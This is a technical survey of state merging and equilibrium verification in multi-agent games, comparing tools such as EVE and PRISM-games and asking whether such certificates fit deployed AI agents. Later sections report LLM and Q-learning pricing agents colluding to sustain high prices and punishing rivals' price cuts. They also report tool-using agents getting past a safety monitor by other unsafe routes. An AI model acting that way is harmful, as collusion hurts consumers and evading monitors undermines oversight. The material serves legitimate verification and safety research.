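Approximate bisimulation relaxes bisimilarity by allowing the labels of related states, such as temperature readings, to differ by up to ε. Zhang and Zhu study a version for games, in which moves must match as in alternating bisimulation. A group of players can therefore approximately bring about in one system whatever it can bring about in the other. If the reduced system satisfies a temporal specification under a controller, the original can satisfy a looser specification, and Zhang and Zhu show how to derive it.

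Such relations are awkward to use for merging states because closeness is not transitive. For example, if three states that never change have readings of 1, 2 and 3 and the tolerance is 1, the first is close to the second and the second to the third, but the first is not close to the third, so there is no natural way to group them. Spork and colleagues describe the same problem for Markov chains, which are systems with chance but no players. Some notions of approximate bisimulation let errors add up in the expected way but do not yield a quotient. Others yield a quotient but can separate chains that are exactly bisimilar, and for several of these it is NP-complete to decide whether two chains are related.

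Spork and colleagues also bound how much the probability of reaching a target can differ between nearly bisimilar states. Fixing every player's strategy turns a stochastic game into a Markov chain, so such a bound could serve as the d in the lemma. It would have to hold for every choice of strategies, including every deviation, and both games would need the same strategies.

In the three-player example, any distance that extends bisimilarity or alternating bisimilarity is 0 between the larger game and the merged one, yet the equilibrium that reaches s₄ has no counterpart in the merged game with a regret below 1/4. A bound that shrinks to zero with such a distance therefore cannot guarantee that the real system's run-based equilibria have near-equilibrium counterparts in the reduced model.

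## What do equilibrium-checking tools do about reduction?

Whether a certificate stays valid when states are merged depends on which strategies the check allows, and most engineers leave that choice to their tool. EVE, PRALINE and MCMAS can look for equilibria in games without chance, and PRISM-games can do so in games with chance. Storm does not compute equilibria, but it has the most developed reductions.

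| Tool | Strategies | Equilibria covered | Reductions | Certificates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVE | computation-based | all Nash equilibria | none built in | existential and universal |
| PRALINE | run-based | finds one Nash equilibrium | none reported | existence of an equilibrium |
| MCMAS | memoryless | whatever a Strategy Logic formula describes | binary decision diagrams | truth of the formula |
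| PRISM-games | based on past states and joint actions, may randomise | one subgame-perfect equilibrium, chosen by total payoff | groups players into two coalitions | existential |
| Storm | those of a single decision-maker | none | bisimulation minimisation, game-based abstraction | bounds over all behaviour |

The rows for PRALINE and MCMAS follow the account of Gutierrez and colleagues, who built EVE as an alternative to both.

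### How EVE uses past actions

EVE implements the 2020 checking procedure. Users describe each agent as a module that controls some Boolean variables. A module has a list of commands, each with a condition and an update to the module's variables, and the agent chooses among the commands whose conditions hold. Conditions can refer to other modules' variables, so it is natural to assume that agents written this way all see what the others do.

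The procedure requires the set of states from which the other players can punish a given player j. EVE finds these states by solving a parity game, in which two sides move along a graph whose states are labelled with numbers. The first side wins if the smallest number that recurs forever is even. This side consists of all the players except j, who commit to their actions at each step before j chooses its own. The punishing states for j are exactly those from which the first side wins.

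EVE then builds the equilibrium strategies as finite machines that read joint actions. Each machine has a record of who deviated, which stays empty while everyone follows the plan. If a joint action differs from the plan only in player j's action, the machine records j as the deviator and punishes j from then on. In the merged three-player game, a machine that read only states could not identify the deviator.

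Gutierrez and colleagues call these strategies "bisimulation-invariant" in the 2020 paper because bisimilar games have the same equilibria when players use such strategies. In earlier sections, the term instead meant run-based strategies that ignore differences between bisimilar histories.

EVE does not merge bisimilar states itself. A user can minimise the model beforehand with any program that merges only bisimilar states, and EVE's answers will stay the same. The earlier warning about existential certificates still applies if the real agents see only states.

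### EVE against PRALINE and MCMAS

Gutierrez and colleagues compared the three tools on two protocols. In the first, servers alternate between serving clients and exchanging updates, and each server wants to exchange updates infinitely often. In the second, processes vote on which of them may write to a shared data item. The table shows how many seconds each tool took to decide whether an equilibrium exists, with a two-hour limit.

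| Protocol | Players | Transitions | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| updates | 4 | 81 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 761 |
| updates | 6 | 729 | 17 | 255 | over limit |
| updates | 8 | 6,561 | 4,697 | over limit | over limit |
| voting | 5 | 112 | 1.4 | 6.9 | 1,729 |
| voting | 7 | 576 | 33 | 2,160 | over limit |
| voting | 8 | 1,280 | 167 | over limit | over limit |

The differences are larger for existential certificates. With four servers, EVE took 3.5 seconds, PRALINE 548 and MCMAS 3,258. Part of this gap arises because PRALINE and MCMAS cannot check such certificates directly, so Gutierrez and colleagues had to give them a game with two extra players, using the construction described earlier.

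EVE's strategies use more information than those of the other tools, which makes its problem easier. There is only one suspect after any deviation, so EVE can solve one parity game per player and reuse the answers for every set of possible winners, whereas PRALINE has to solve the suspect game of Bouyer and colleagues. The EVE paper presents the tool's speed as an achievement given the extra information, but the timings compare programs that solve different problems and do not show that EVE would be faster at finding run-based equilibria.

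### The same game before and after merging

The second experiment used the three-player game and its merged version, both enlarged with extra layers of states. Each cell gives the tool's answer to whether an equilibrium exists and its running time in seconds, with a limit of one hour.

| Game | States | EVE | PRALINE | MCMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| larger | 6 | yes, 1.1 | yes, 1.2 | yes, 0.02 |
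| merged | 5 | yes, 0.8 | no, 0.8 | no, 0.04 |
| larger | 12 | yes, 7.5 | yes, 8.9 | no, 65 |
| merged | 11 | yes, 3.9 | no, 4.4 | no, 6.3 |
| larger | 51 | yes, 1,314 | yes, 1,564 | over limit |
| merged | 50 | yes, 656 | no, 790 | over limit |

Merging states changes PRALINE's answers at every size but never changes EVE's. Both tools are correct, but they assume different kinds of strategy. If an engineer minimised the model and then ran PRALINE, the answer would be correct for the minimised model but not necessarily for the original.

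The table also shows why engineers want to merge states. Both EVE and PRALINE took about twice as long on the game with 51 states as on the one with 50. Only EVE's users can merge states to save this time without risking a different answer.

MCMAS found the equilibrium in the six-state game but missed it in the twelve-state game. Gutierrez and colleagues attribute this to its memoryless strategies. Checking only such strategies can give wrong results even when no states have been merged. Suppose a single player repeatedly chooses to go left, to a state labelled p, or right, to a state labelled q, and returns to the same place each time. Its goal is to visit both. A memoryless player always goes the same way, so it can never succeed, and all its strategies count as equilibria. A check with memoryless strategies would certify that no equilibrium visits both p and q, but a player that remembers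 its last move can visit both by alternating.

### What merging cannot speed up

A third experiment suggests that reducing the number of states would solve only part of EVE's problem. Two robots had to cross a grid with random obstacles, as in the warehouse example. On four-by-four grids, which gave 40 states on average, EVE took an average of 1.6 seconds to look for an equilibrium without collisions. On five-by-five grids, the average number of states rose to 94, but the average time rose to 22.5 seconds.

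Most of this jump comes from the safety property. A coordinate on the larger grid needs three bits instead of two, so the formula that compares the robots' positions is longer and its automaton is much larger. Merging bisimilar states in the model does not shorten the formula. Gutierrez and colleagues conclude that translating the goals and the model into a parity game is the main bottleneck, and that EVE is much faster once it has that game. Najib's student project proposal, *Faster Parity Games Solver for Faster Rational Verification*, would replace EVE's parity-game solver with a faster one, but this would speed up only the step after the bottleneck.

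### Is EVE still the only tool of its kind?

In 2020, Gutierrez and colleagues described EVE as the first and only tool that checks temporal properties of equilibria in a way that merging bisimilar states cannot affect. The claim still appears to hold in late 2026 for games with LTL goals. Research on rational verification has mostly used run-based strategies. In *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (2023), Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues use them because they are standard, but acknowledge the advantage of strategies based on past actions.

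Their paper also suggests avoiding the problem by changing the solution concept. They study the core, the set of outcomes from which no group of players can profitably deviate together. In their first version, a deviation counts as profitable only if every member of the group benefits whatever the remaining players do. Gutierrez and colleagues show that ATL\* can express this version, so merging bisimilar states cannot affect it.

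In the three-player game, the play that goes straight to s₄ belongs to the core both before and after merging. Neither player 1 nor player 2 can force a win alone, and they cannot both win. Player 3 does not have to choose in advance which of them to stop, because the definition of the core treats each deviation separately and allows for every possible reply to it. The disadvantage is that the core can be too cautious a prediction of what players will do, because it rules out a profitable deviation if the others could punish it, even if they have no reason to.

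PRISM-games treats strategies most like EVE does, letting them depend on past states and past joint actions. In a game without chance, the joint actions determine the states, so these are computation-based strategies that can also randomise. But PRISM-games solves a different equilibrium problem from EVE.

### One equilibrium chosen for its total payoff

Kwiatkowska and colleagues added equilibria to PRISM-games by dividing the players into two coalitions, each of which tries to maximise a probability or an expected reward. The tool looks for a subgame-perfect equilibrium with the highest total payoff (a social-welfare optimum). If the goals have no time limit, it looks for an ε-equilibrium instead, since an exact one may not exist. The tool treats each coalition as one player with one objective, so the result does not show that members with goals of their own would want to follow the strategies.

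The method works backwards from the end of the game. At each state, the possible actions and the values of the next states form a one-step matrix game. The tool finds all of this game's equilibria and keeps the one with the highest total payoff. If several are tied, it picks one with equal payoffs if there is one, and otherwise the one that is best for the first coalition.

In a hunting game from the same paper, player 1 and a coalition of two others decide whether to cooperate. The game has three equilibria. One gives player 1 a payoff of 6 and the coalition 9, while the other two each give player 1 a payoff of 2 and the coalition 4. PRISM-games selects the first, so a check that player 1 receives at least 6 passes. This result supports an existential certificate but not a universal one, because player 1 receives only 2 in the other equilibria.

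Several equilibria may also share the highest total and lead to different outcomes. In the earlier example of the shared wireless channel, suppose each user has enough energy for one transmission. If each only wants its own message to get through eventually, there are two optimal equilibria, one for each order in which the users can take turns. The claim that user 1 transmits first is true in one and false in the other.

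### Why merging does not change the selected values

Merging bisimilar states cannot change the values this method computes if bisimilar states also have the same rewards. Suppose the tool has already assigned equal values to bisimilar successor states. Two bisimilar states then have the same matrix game, because each joint action leads to each class of states with the same probability. The tie-breaking rule therefore gives both states the same values, and the same argument applies one step further back.

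Solving the quotient could save a lot of time, because the tool would then solve one matrix game per class instead of one per state. Kwiatkowska and colleagues report that their program spends most of its time on matrix games. It took about five minutes to build and check a communication protocol model with 2.3 million states, most of which offered little choice. A model of two users sharing a channel had only 25,921 states but took almost two hours, because both users had choices in nearly every state.

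Merging preserves the values because the method leaves out the equilibria that merging would remove. In the earlier example of two agents who may enter a deal, the matrix game is the same at u and u′, the two states that can follow the coin toss, and its best equilibria give payoffs of either 1 and 0 or 0 and 1. The tie-breaking rule favours player 1 at both states, so player 2 expects nothing from the deal and stays out. Each player's value at the start is therefore 1/3, and the total is 2/3.

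But the agents can also use the coin to take turns, which is a subgame-perfect equilibrium that gives each of them 1/2, for a total of 1. Choosing the highest total at every step therefore does not always give the highest total for the whole game. This means an engineer cannot treat the reported total as an upper limit for all equilibria, although such a limit would have been a useful universal certificate.

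Version 3.2 of PRISM-games, released in November 2023, added support for correlated equilibria, in which a trusted device draws a random signal and recommends an action to each player. The players follow the recommendations because none of them gains by ignoring its own.

Such a device can replace a random signal that merging has removed. In the merged version of the deal, it can recommend a to both agents or b to both with equal probability, which again gives each agent 1/2. But the real agents may have no shared signal, in which case the check would find an equilibrium that they cannot play.

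*Robust Verification of Concurrent Stochastic Games* (He and Parker, 2026) extends PRISM-games to models in which the engineer knows only a range for each transition probability. The tool then assumes the worst case within these ranges. This covers errors in the probabilities but not equilibria lost through reduction. In the deal, u and u′ have exactly the same probabilities, so merging them creates no range to which the method could apply.

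### Limits on any tool that covers all equilibria

A tool for games of chance might compute one equilibrium instead of checking them all because questions about the full set of equilibria can be undecidable. Brice studies the constrained existence problem, which asks whether a game has an equilibrium that gives each player a payoff within a given range. This problem is undecidable if players can randomise and want to maximise their expected payoffs, even when payoffs depend only on where the game ends. No tool can therefore correctly answer every existential or universal question about such games.

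Brice shows that the problem becomes NP-complete if every player is extremely risk-averse or extremely risk-seeking. In games without chance, constrained existence for subgame-perfect equilibria is NP-complete when players have parity goals or maximise a long-run average. It is undecidable in energy games, where each player must keep a resource from running out.

Brice also proposes a remedy for vacuous certificates. If a designer has fixed one component's strategy and the other players have no subgame-perfect response to it, the check considers the responses closest to subgame-perfect. When players maximise long-run averages, the check runs in polynomial time, given a solver for NP problems.

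### What Storm's reductions preserve

Storm analyses Markov chains and Markov decision processes, which have at most one decision-maker. *The Probabilistic Model Checker Storm* describes two reductions, one of which is bisimulation minimisation. It preserves a whole class of properties, so it may keep distinctions that are irrelevant to a particular property. With few exceptions, it also requires building the full model first.

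Game-based abstraction avoids both problems by merging states that behave differently. The abstract model then has uncertainty about what the decision-maker will choose and about which original state a merged state stands for. Storm keeps these separate by assigning each to a different player in a stochastic game. Solving the game gives lower and upper bounds on both the smallest and the largest probability the decision-maker could achieve in the original model. If the bounds are too far apart, Storm splits some merged states and tries again. It builds the abstract game directly from the program that describes the model, so it can handle some infinite models.

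Neither player in this game stands for an agent with its own goal, so the game's solution does not describe an equilibrium of the original system. An engineer could use Storm on a multi-agent system by treating all the agents as one decision-maker, and the results would then cover everything the agents could do. In the three-player game, the probability of reaching s₄ can be anything from 0 to 1, both before and after merging. The engineer could not tell from these bounds that only the larger game has an equilibrium that reaches s₄ for certain.

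The bounds can still provide a universal certificate without any equilibrium analysis. If the probability of a crash is at most 1% whatever the agents do, it is at most 1% in every equilibrium, and neither of Storm's reductions affects this conclusion. This is a sensible first check because it takes relatively little computation, but it fails for the two robots at the junction, just as ordinary model checking did.

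### Checking strategies that are already known

An operator who installs the agents' software may already have a strategy for each of them. The task is then to check whether these particular strategies form an equilibrium. For finite-memory strategies and goals of reaching a target, this takes three steps:

1. Fix all the strategies. The game becomes a Markov chain, which gives each player's probability of success.
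2. For each player in turn, fix only the other players' strategies. The game becomes a Markov decision process, which gives the highest probability of success that this player could achieve by deviating.
3. Compare the two numbers for each player. The strategies form a Nash equilibrium exactly when no player could do better by deviating.

Storm can analyse both kinds of model, and its bisimulation minimisation is safe here because no model has more than one decision-maker. But the operator must fix the strategies before merging any states. In the larger three-player game, player 3 responds differently to s₁ and s₁′. With these responses in the model, the two states have different futures and the minimiser keeps them separate. If it merges them first, the reduced model no longer contains the strategy that the operator wants to check.

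Checking whether given strategies form an equilibrium is often easier than reasoning about all equilibria. The tool EAGLE performs this check for games without chance whose goals are written in the temporal logic CTL. Gutierrez and colleagues note that the check takes at most exponential time, whereas deciding whether such a game has any equilibrium can take doubly exponential time.

The advantage can disappear in games of chance. In the fixed-length games that Rajasekaran and Vardi study, checking whether given strategies form a Nash equilibrium is as hard in the worst case as finding a subgame-perfect equilibrium by working backwards. Even when the input to the check is short, the models in the three steps above can be enormous. This is because combining the machines that represent the players' strategies multiplies their numbers of states, and a number of steps written with n binary digits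 can be almost 2ⁿ.

Checking for a subgame-perfect equilibrium is probably easier than checking for a Nash equilibrium, because the checker only has to test every history for a profitable change to a single action. A Nash equilibrium may contain poor choices after histories that the players never reach, so the checker has to work out the best complete deviation, one step at a time. Rajasekaran and Vardi attribute the difference in difficulty to this sequential work, since much of the subgame-perfect check can run in parallel.

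One check can refute a universal certificate if the strategies checked form an equilibrium that violates the property. Checking strategies one at a time cannot normally prove such a certificate, because a game usually has infinitely many strategies.

Rounding errors matter in these comparisons because a player may be almost indifferent between its strategy and a deviation. Value iteration, the usual numerical method for such models, can stop before reaching the accuracy the user requested. Storm offers versions of value iteration that guarantee this accuracy apart from rounding, and it also offers exact arithmetic, which is slower. If every computed probability is within d of the true value, strategies that pass the check form at least a 2d-equilibrium.

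## Do these conditions hold for AI agents in use?

The tools described so far all start from a model in which an engineer has specified each agent's goals, possible actions and observations. Nobody can simply read these off a neural network's weights. As of December 2026, no published safety case for a deployed AI system appears to rest on an equilibrium certificate for a quotient. Some researchers have verified learned agents on reduced models without considering equilibria, and others have computed equilibria among AI agents without merging any states.

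### Merging states for agents that learn

El Mqirmi, Belardinelli and León (2021), in *An Abstraction-based Method to Check Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement-Learning Behaviors (Extended Version)*, applied bisimulation to agents whose neural networks learn from rewards how to act. They used a stutter bisimulation, which ignores steps that change no label, so one move in the reduced model can stand for a sequence of actions, such as crossing a room. They proved that this bisimulation preserves a fragment of the probabilistic temporal logic PCTL. A formula in this fragment can require the probability that the cameras catch agent 1 to be below 0.15, but it cannot refer to the next step or a deadline.

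El Mqirmi and colleagues tested three agents that had to collect six flags and reach a goal area while avoiding cameras, in a game with about 820 million states. They generated 1,000 joint plans for the reduced model and checked them with the model checker Storm, and only one met every requirement. During training, a shield (a program that blocks forbidden actions) kept the agents to this plan. Storm calculated the second agent's risk of capture as 29.7% under pessimistic assumptions, just below the limit of 30%, and the trained agent's measured rate was 11.8%. When the agents trained without the shield, they broke the plan in 61% of episodes.

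The guarantee covers one joint plan that the designer chose and does not cover equilibria. In the reduced model all three agents share one reward, so their interests never conflict. In training, each agent also earned a reward for every flag it picked up itself, which could have made them rivals, but the shield blocked departures from the plan whether or not they would have increased an agent's reward. The agents' policies depend only on the current state, so no agent could punish another for past conduct. El Mqirmi and colleagues left competitive games to future work.

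### Verifying language-model agents

Most AI agents now in use are language-model agents, in which a large language model chooses the next tool call, message or other action. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 38 studies on how to specify, verify and enforce the safety of such agents. Thirteen rely on temporal logic, and others use automata, theorem provers or planning languages. None of the review's categories involves games or equilibria. The review may have missed studies that do, because none of its eight search strings mentioned games, and a repeat of the search in September 2026 found ten eligible studies that the first search had missed.

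Fifteen of the 38 studies check an agent's plan before the agent acts, and most of these need a finite workflow graph that an engineer specifies in advance. Merging bisimilar states also needs such a graph. One way to get one is to model only the software around the language model. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (2026) describes AgentVerify, a tool that represents this software as a finite-state machine, lets the language model return any answer, and checks LTL formulas on the result. This is ordinary model checking, so merging bisimilar states is safe, but the check cannot use the fact that agents pursue goals.

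*Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (Albayaydh and Zhao, 2026) comes closer to game theory. It studies Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard for messages between agents that more than 150 organisations have adopted. A2A specifies how agents find one another and delegate tasks, but does nothing to make a negotiation efficient or hard to manipulate. Albayaydh and Zhao add a layer that checks each message against the rules of a negotiation protocol before delivering it, which they describe as deliberately lighter than model checking. The layer enforces the protocol's rules but does not determine what self-interested agents will do within them.

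### Small games estimated from simulated agents

Other researchers have used the simulation method described earlier to build payoff tables with AI agents as the players. In *Game of Phones* (2026), language models play phone scammers and "baiters" who try to waste the scammers' time, and the equilibrium of the resulting table is a benchmark for how well the models play. *CoopEval* (2026) builds tables in which each player's only choice is which language model plays for it.

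Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, use the method to ask whether firms would rationally choose pricing agents that collude. A strategy in their table combines a pretrained pricing policy with a rule for adapting it during play. The policies come from language models and two simpler learning methods, Q-learning and UCB. Luo and colleagues group the policies by how well they cooperate with their training partner and how well they perform against an opponent that exploits them. When the firms had equal costs, each of the three methods had at least one equilibrium with collusive prices. Unequal costs made collusion much weaker among Q-learning agents.

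These tables reduce a game by limiting its strategies, whereas a quotient merges its states. *Ranking Joint Policies in Dynamic Games using Evolutionary Dynamics* (2025) calls the strategies in such a table an abstraction of the players' actions, because each one is a whole style of play. The simulations run on the full game, so the reduction removes no evidence of past deviations, and an agent can still react to anything it sees. A collusive equilibrium in Luo and colleagues' table refutes the claim that rational choice among these strategies always leads to competitive prices, but a firm might still gain by using a strategy outside the table.

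### What the agents can see

Which certificates are sound depends on what the real agents observe, which varies a great deal between systems. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) gave each of two firms a pricing agent built on GPT-4. Before setting a price, an agent saw both firms' prices for the last 100 periods, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written to itself. The prices are the players' actions, so these agents can use computation-based strategies, and their notes can carry information past the 100-period window. In the repeated prisoner's dilemmas of *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025), language models likewise see every past action and payoff over ten rounds.

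Other agents see less. The Q-learning agents in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) remember only the last pair of prices. In the simulated trading market in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* (Tran and Yu, 2026), some agents see only the total of all orders, which mixes the rival's order with random ones.

| Agents | What each one sees | Closest strategy model |
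|---|---|---|
| pricing agents of Fish and colleagues | all recent prices, own sales and profits, own notes | computation-based |
| players in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* | all past actions and payoffs | computation-based |
| Q-learning agents of Lopes de Moraes and De Losso | last period's prices | memoryless, on states that record the last joint action |
| some traders of Tran and Yu | total orders, including random ones | trace-based, with chance |
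| agents of El Mqirmi and colleagues | current state | memoryless |
| agents that communicate over A2A | their own messages and the senders' identities | a different partial view for each agent |

Tran and Yu's market shows that the difference matters in practice. They told the language model Qwen3-8B to punish a rival that traded too aggressively. When the model could see the rival's orders, it responded clearly to a forced deviation. When it could see only the total, it raised false alarms and its response to the deviation was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so deviating was profitable. A check that uses computation-based strategies would include a threat that these agents cannot carry out.

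On A2A, agents exchange messages in pairs, so an agent may not know what two others have agreed. Each agent publishes an Agent Card describing itself, and version 1.0 of the standard lets agents sign their cards to prevent impersonation. Without reliable identities, an agent has more suspects when another agent breaks a promise to it, and it cannot be sure which one to punish.

Modellers can easily overlook an audit log, which can disappear from the reduced model while the agents still react to it, like the name of the last rule-breaker on the trading platform. Computation-based strategies make up for a missing log of past actions, but not for a missing log of chance events. In a variant of Fish and colleagues' market, demand varies at random from period to period. An agent that understood the market could work out each demand shock from the prices and its own sales, and so could its rival.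 The shocks do not affect later demand, so a minimiser would remove any record of them, but the two agents could use them to take turns, like the coin toss in the earlier deal.

### A market that shrinks to one state

The pricing experiments also show that a quotient can hide retaliation completely. When demand is not random, it depends only on the current period's prices. Suppose each state of the real system records the last prices but its label doesn't, and profits depend on the joint action. Then all the states have the same label, and each joint action leads to the same next state from all of them, so they are all bisimilar and the quotient has a single state.

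A run-based strategy on this quotient can depend only on the number of periods that have passed. Firms therefore cannot respond to a price cut, so in equilibrium each firm must set its best price for the current period. If the one-period game has only one equilibrium, a run-based check will certify that the firms always charge the competitive price. The certificate is false if the real agents see past prices and care enough about later profits, because they can then sustain higher prices by threatening to answer any cut with cuts of their own.

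This is the failure described earlier, for two players whose goals depend on actions. A computation-based check on the single-state model would find the collusive equilibria, and so would a run-based check on a model whose labels include the last prices. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso use 15 possible prices, so that second model has 225 states, no two of which can be merged.

### Do AI agents punish and reward past conduct?

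Fish and colleagues told their agents to maximise long-run profit and did not mention collusion. They ran 21 markets of 300 periods with each of two prompts. Prices rose well above the competitive level under both prompts, and under one, total profits came close to those of a monopolist. A repeat in February 2026 with GPT-5.2 gave an average price of 1.79, between the competitive price of 1.47 and the monopoly price of 1.92.

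Two kinds of evidence suggest that fear of retaliation plays a part. In a regression, a one-unit increase in a rival's previous price was associated with an increase of 0.10 in an agent's price under the prompt that led to higher prices, and 0.02 under the other prompt. In a separate test, the markets were reset to earlier periods and an agent's plans were replaced with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price rose by 0.039 on average, about 5% of a monopolist's markup.

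The second experiment shows that such plans affect an agent's prices, but it does not show that its rival would have retaliated. The regression cannot show this either, because prices also move together when each firm just chooses its best current price. Tran and Yu reproduced the positive coefficient with an agent they had told to consider only current profit.

Tran and Yu therefore test retaliation directly. They copy a running market, force one agent in the copy to cut its price by 10% for one period, and compare the rival's next price in the two versions. Both versions use the same random seeds, so any difference comes from the cut, as far as the software allows. A response of 1 means the rival lowers its price by the full amount of the cut. A firm that only maximises current profit would have a response of about 0.3 to 0.4.

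GPT-5.2 was the only one of nine language-model pricing agents acting on a prompt alone that punished. Its response was 1.01, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight sessions. Several other models wrote about price wars or retaliation but never retaliated, so an agent's written plans are a poor guide to the strategies a certificate should cover.

Tran and Yu trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, by reinforcement learning. One version trained against a rival that copied its last price (tit-for-tat), and another against a cheater that often undercut the monopoly price. Each version then played against a copy of itself. The table gives results for the first training run of each, with profits and gains in units of one period's competitive profit.

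| Training rival | Profit per period | Response to a 10% cut | Gain from the cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| tit-for-tat | 1.50 | 0.00 | +0.39 |
| cheater | 1.49 | 1.00 | −0.18 |

Both pairs charge twice their cost in nearly every period. They differ only in how they respond to a price cut, which never happens in normal play, so nobody could tell them apart by watching the market. The first version learned to avoid cuts that would be punished, but not to punish its rival's cuts. The second learned to match its rival's cuts, which incidentally enforces high prices when it plays against a copy of itself.

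This enforcement appeared in only four of nine training runs. Price cuts of up to 5% were profitable even when the rival matched them, so the two agents are not in equilibrium. They do respond to past actions, however, which a strategy on the one-state quotient cannot do.

### Do trained agents play equilibria?

Q-learning agents provide the largest sample. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) finds that, in sessions that reached an equilibrium, the agents punish a deviation for one period, then gradually return to high prices. Their memory is too short to track how long a punishment has lasted, so they raise prices again by matching each other's slightly higher prices.

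Lopes de Moraes and De Losso trained 1,024 pairs of such agents and froze their policies. A standard one-period price cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, which looks like successful deterrence. They then computed each agent's best possible deviation against its partner's frozen policy. This deviation raised profits by 17.5% on average, and in 1,023 of the 1,024 pairs at least one agent could gain. Calvano and colleagues had earlier reported that about half of their sessions reached a Nash equilibrium along the path of play. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso do not dispute that figure, and they used a different training schedule.

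They also doubt that the agents are punishing anything. In 960 pairs, the rival lowered its price even after a forced price increase. When they paired agents from separate training runs, a collusion index fell from 0.67 to 0.13, where 0 is the competitive price and 1 is the monopoly price. The agents had learned a habit that worked with the partner they trained with. Luo and colleagues also found no evidence of credible threats among their pretrained pairs.

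A universal certificate does not cover agents that are not in equilibrium. An engineer could widen the check to include near-equilibria, as for payoff errors, but the allowance would have to be very large. A check that included every choice of strategies from which no agent could gain more than 17.5% by changing only its own strategy would still miss some of these pairs.

Language models do not reliably play equilibria either, even when the right strategy requires no guesses about others. Albayaydh and Zhao ran an auction in which bidding one's true value is optimal whatever the other bidders do. One model bid its true value in all 30 trials, while another did so in only 3.3% of trials, though its bids were close to its true value and the item always went to the bidder who valued it most. In Tran and Yu's trading market, GPT-5.5 traded almost exactly as the one-period equilibrium predicts,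 while weaker models often ignored how the size of the market should affect their orders.

### Do engineers know the agents' goals?

An equilibrium check also needs a goal for each agent, and the goal stated in an agent's prompt may not be the one that explains its behaviour. Fish and colleagues used two prompts, both with the instruction to maximise long-run profit. In one, they added that pricing below a competitor usually sells more, and agents given that prompt charged less. This was not new information, since agents given the other prompt answered correctly whenever Fish and colleagues asked them about it. In another test, they told agents to prefer earlier profits to later ones, which should weaken collusion among rational players, but the average price was almost unchanged, at 1.685 instead of 1.689.

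Changing the currency is an even simpler test. Multiplying all prices and costs by ten only rescales the equilibria. Yet this change altered the relative prices of six of seven agents that Tran and Yu built on openly available models, which no payoff function based on profit alone would explain.

Writing goals and requirements in a formal language is difficult even when people know what they want. Dantas and colleagues report a benchmark in which language models translated task descriptions into a planning language, and only 25% to 34% of the translations had the right meaning. A universal certificate for ten agents needs ten goals as well as the safety property, and a mistake in any goal can change the set of equilibria.

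### The case for equilibrium analysis anyway

Owners can change their agents. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found gains that went unclaimed because the learning algorithm never tried the right deviation. A firm that studied a rival's fixed policy could compute that deviation, and a more capable agent might find it unaided. Equilibrium analysis can therefore help predict which arrangements would last once agents or their owners look harder for an advantage, which matters more as agents improve.

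An operator who chooses all the agents' strategies can also use it. In this case, the owners' interests matter more than the neural networks' unknown goals, and they are often easier to state.

A weaker assumption about rationality avoids some of the doubts. Li, Lorini and Mittelmann (2025), in *Rational Capability in Concurrent Games*, assume only that an agent avoids a strategy if another strategy would give it a better result whatever the other agents do. Their example is almost the same as the junction, but with two vehicles instead of robots. Once one vehicle has crossed, the other has no reason to keep waiting. Moving at the start is still reasonable for either vehicle, because the other might wait, so the weaker assumption does not rule out a crash. Every Nash equilibrium at the junction does avoid one.

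### The case for properties that hold whatever the agents do

A designer who cannot establish the agents' goals, observations or competence can change the system so that the safety property does not depend on them. At the junction, a traffic light that lets only one robot move at a time makes a collision impossible. An ordinary model checker can confirm this, even on the quotient. AgentVerify's treatment of the language model and El Mqirmi and colleagues' shield both follow this approach. For most AI agents now in use, this is the better starting point, because a mistake about an agent's goals cannot invalidate the result.

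However, strict rules can stop agents from doing their work. Dantas and colleagues describe a study of agents that use tools to handle customers' transactions. A monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. Dantas and colleagues stress that this finding comes from a single study.

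Some properties also concern what agents would do in circumstances that never arise. A monitor can enforce a platform's price cap whatever the agents do. But a monitor that only reads the record of prices could not distinguish Tran and Yu's two pairs, only one of which would punish a firm for charging less. To find out which pair it has, a regulator would have to force a price cut in a copy of the market, or analyse the agents' strategies on a model that still records past prices.
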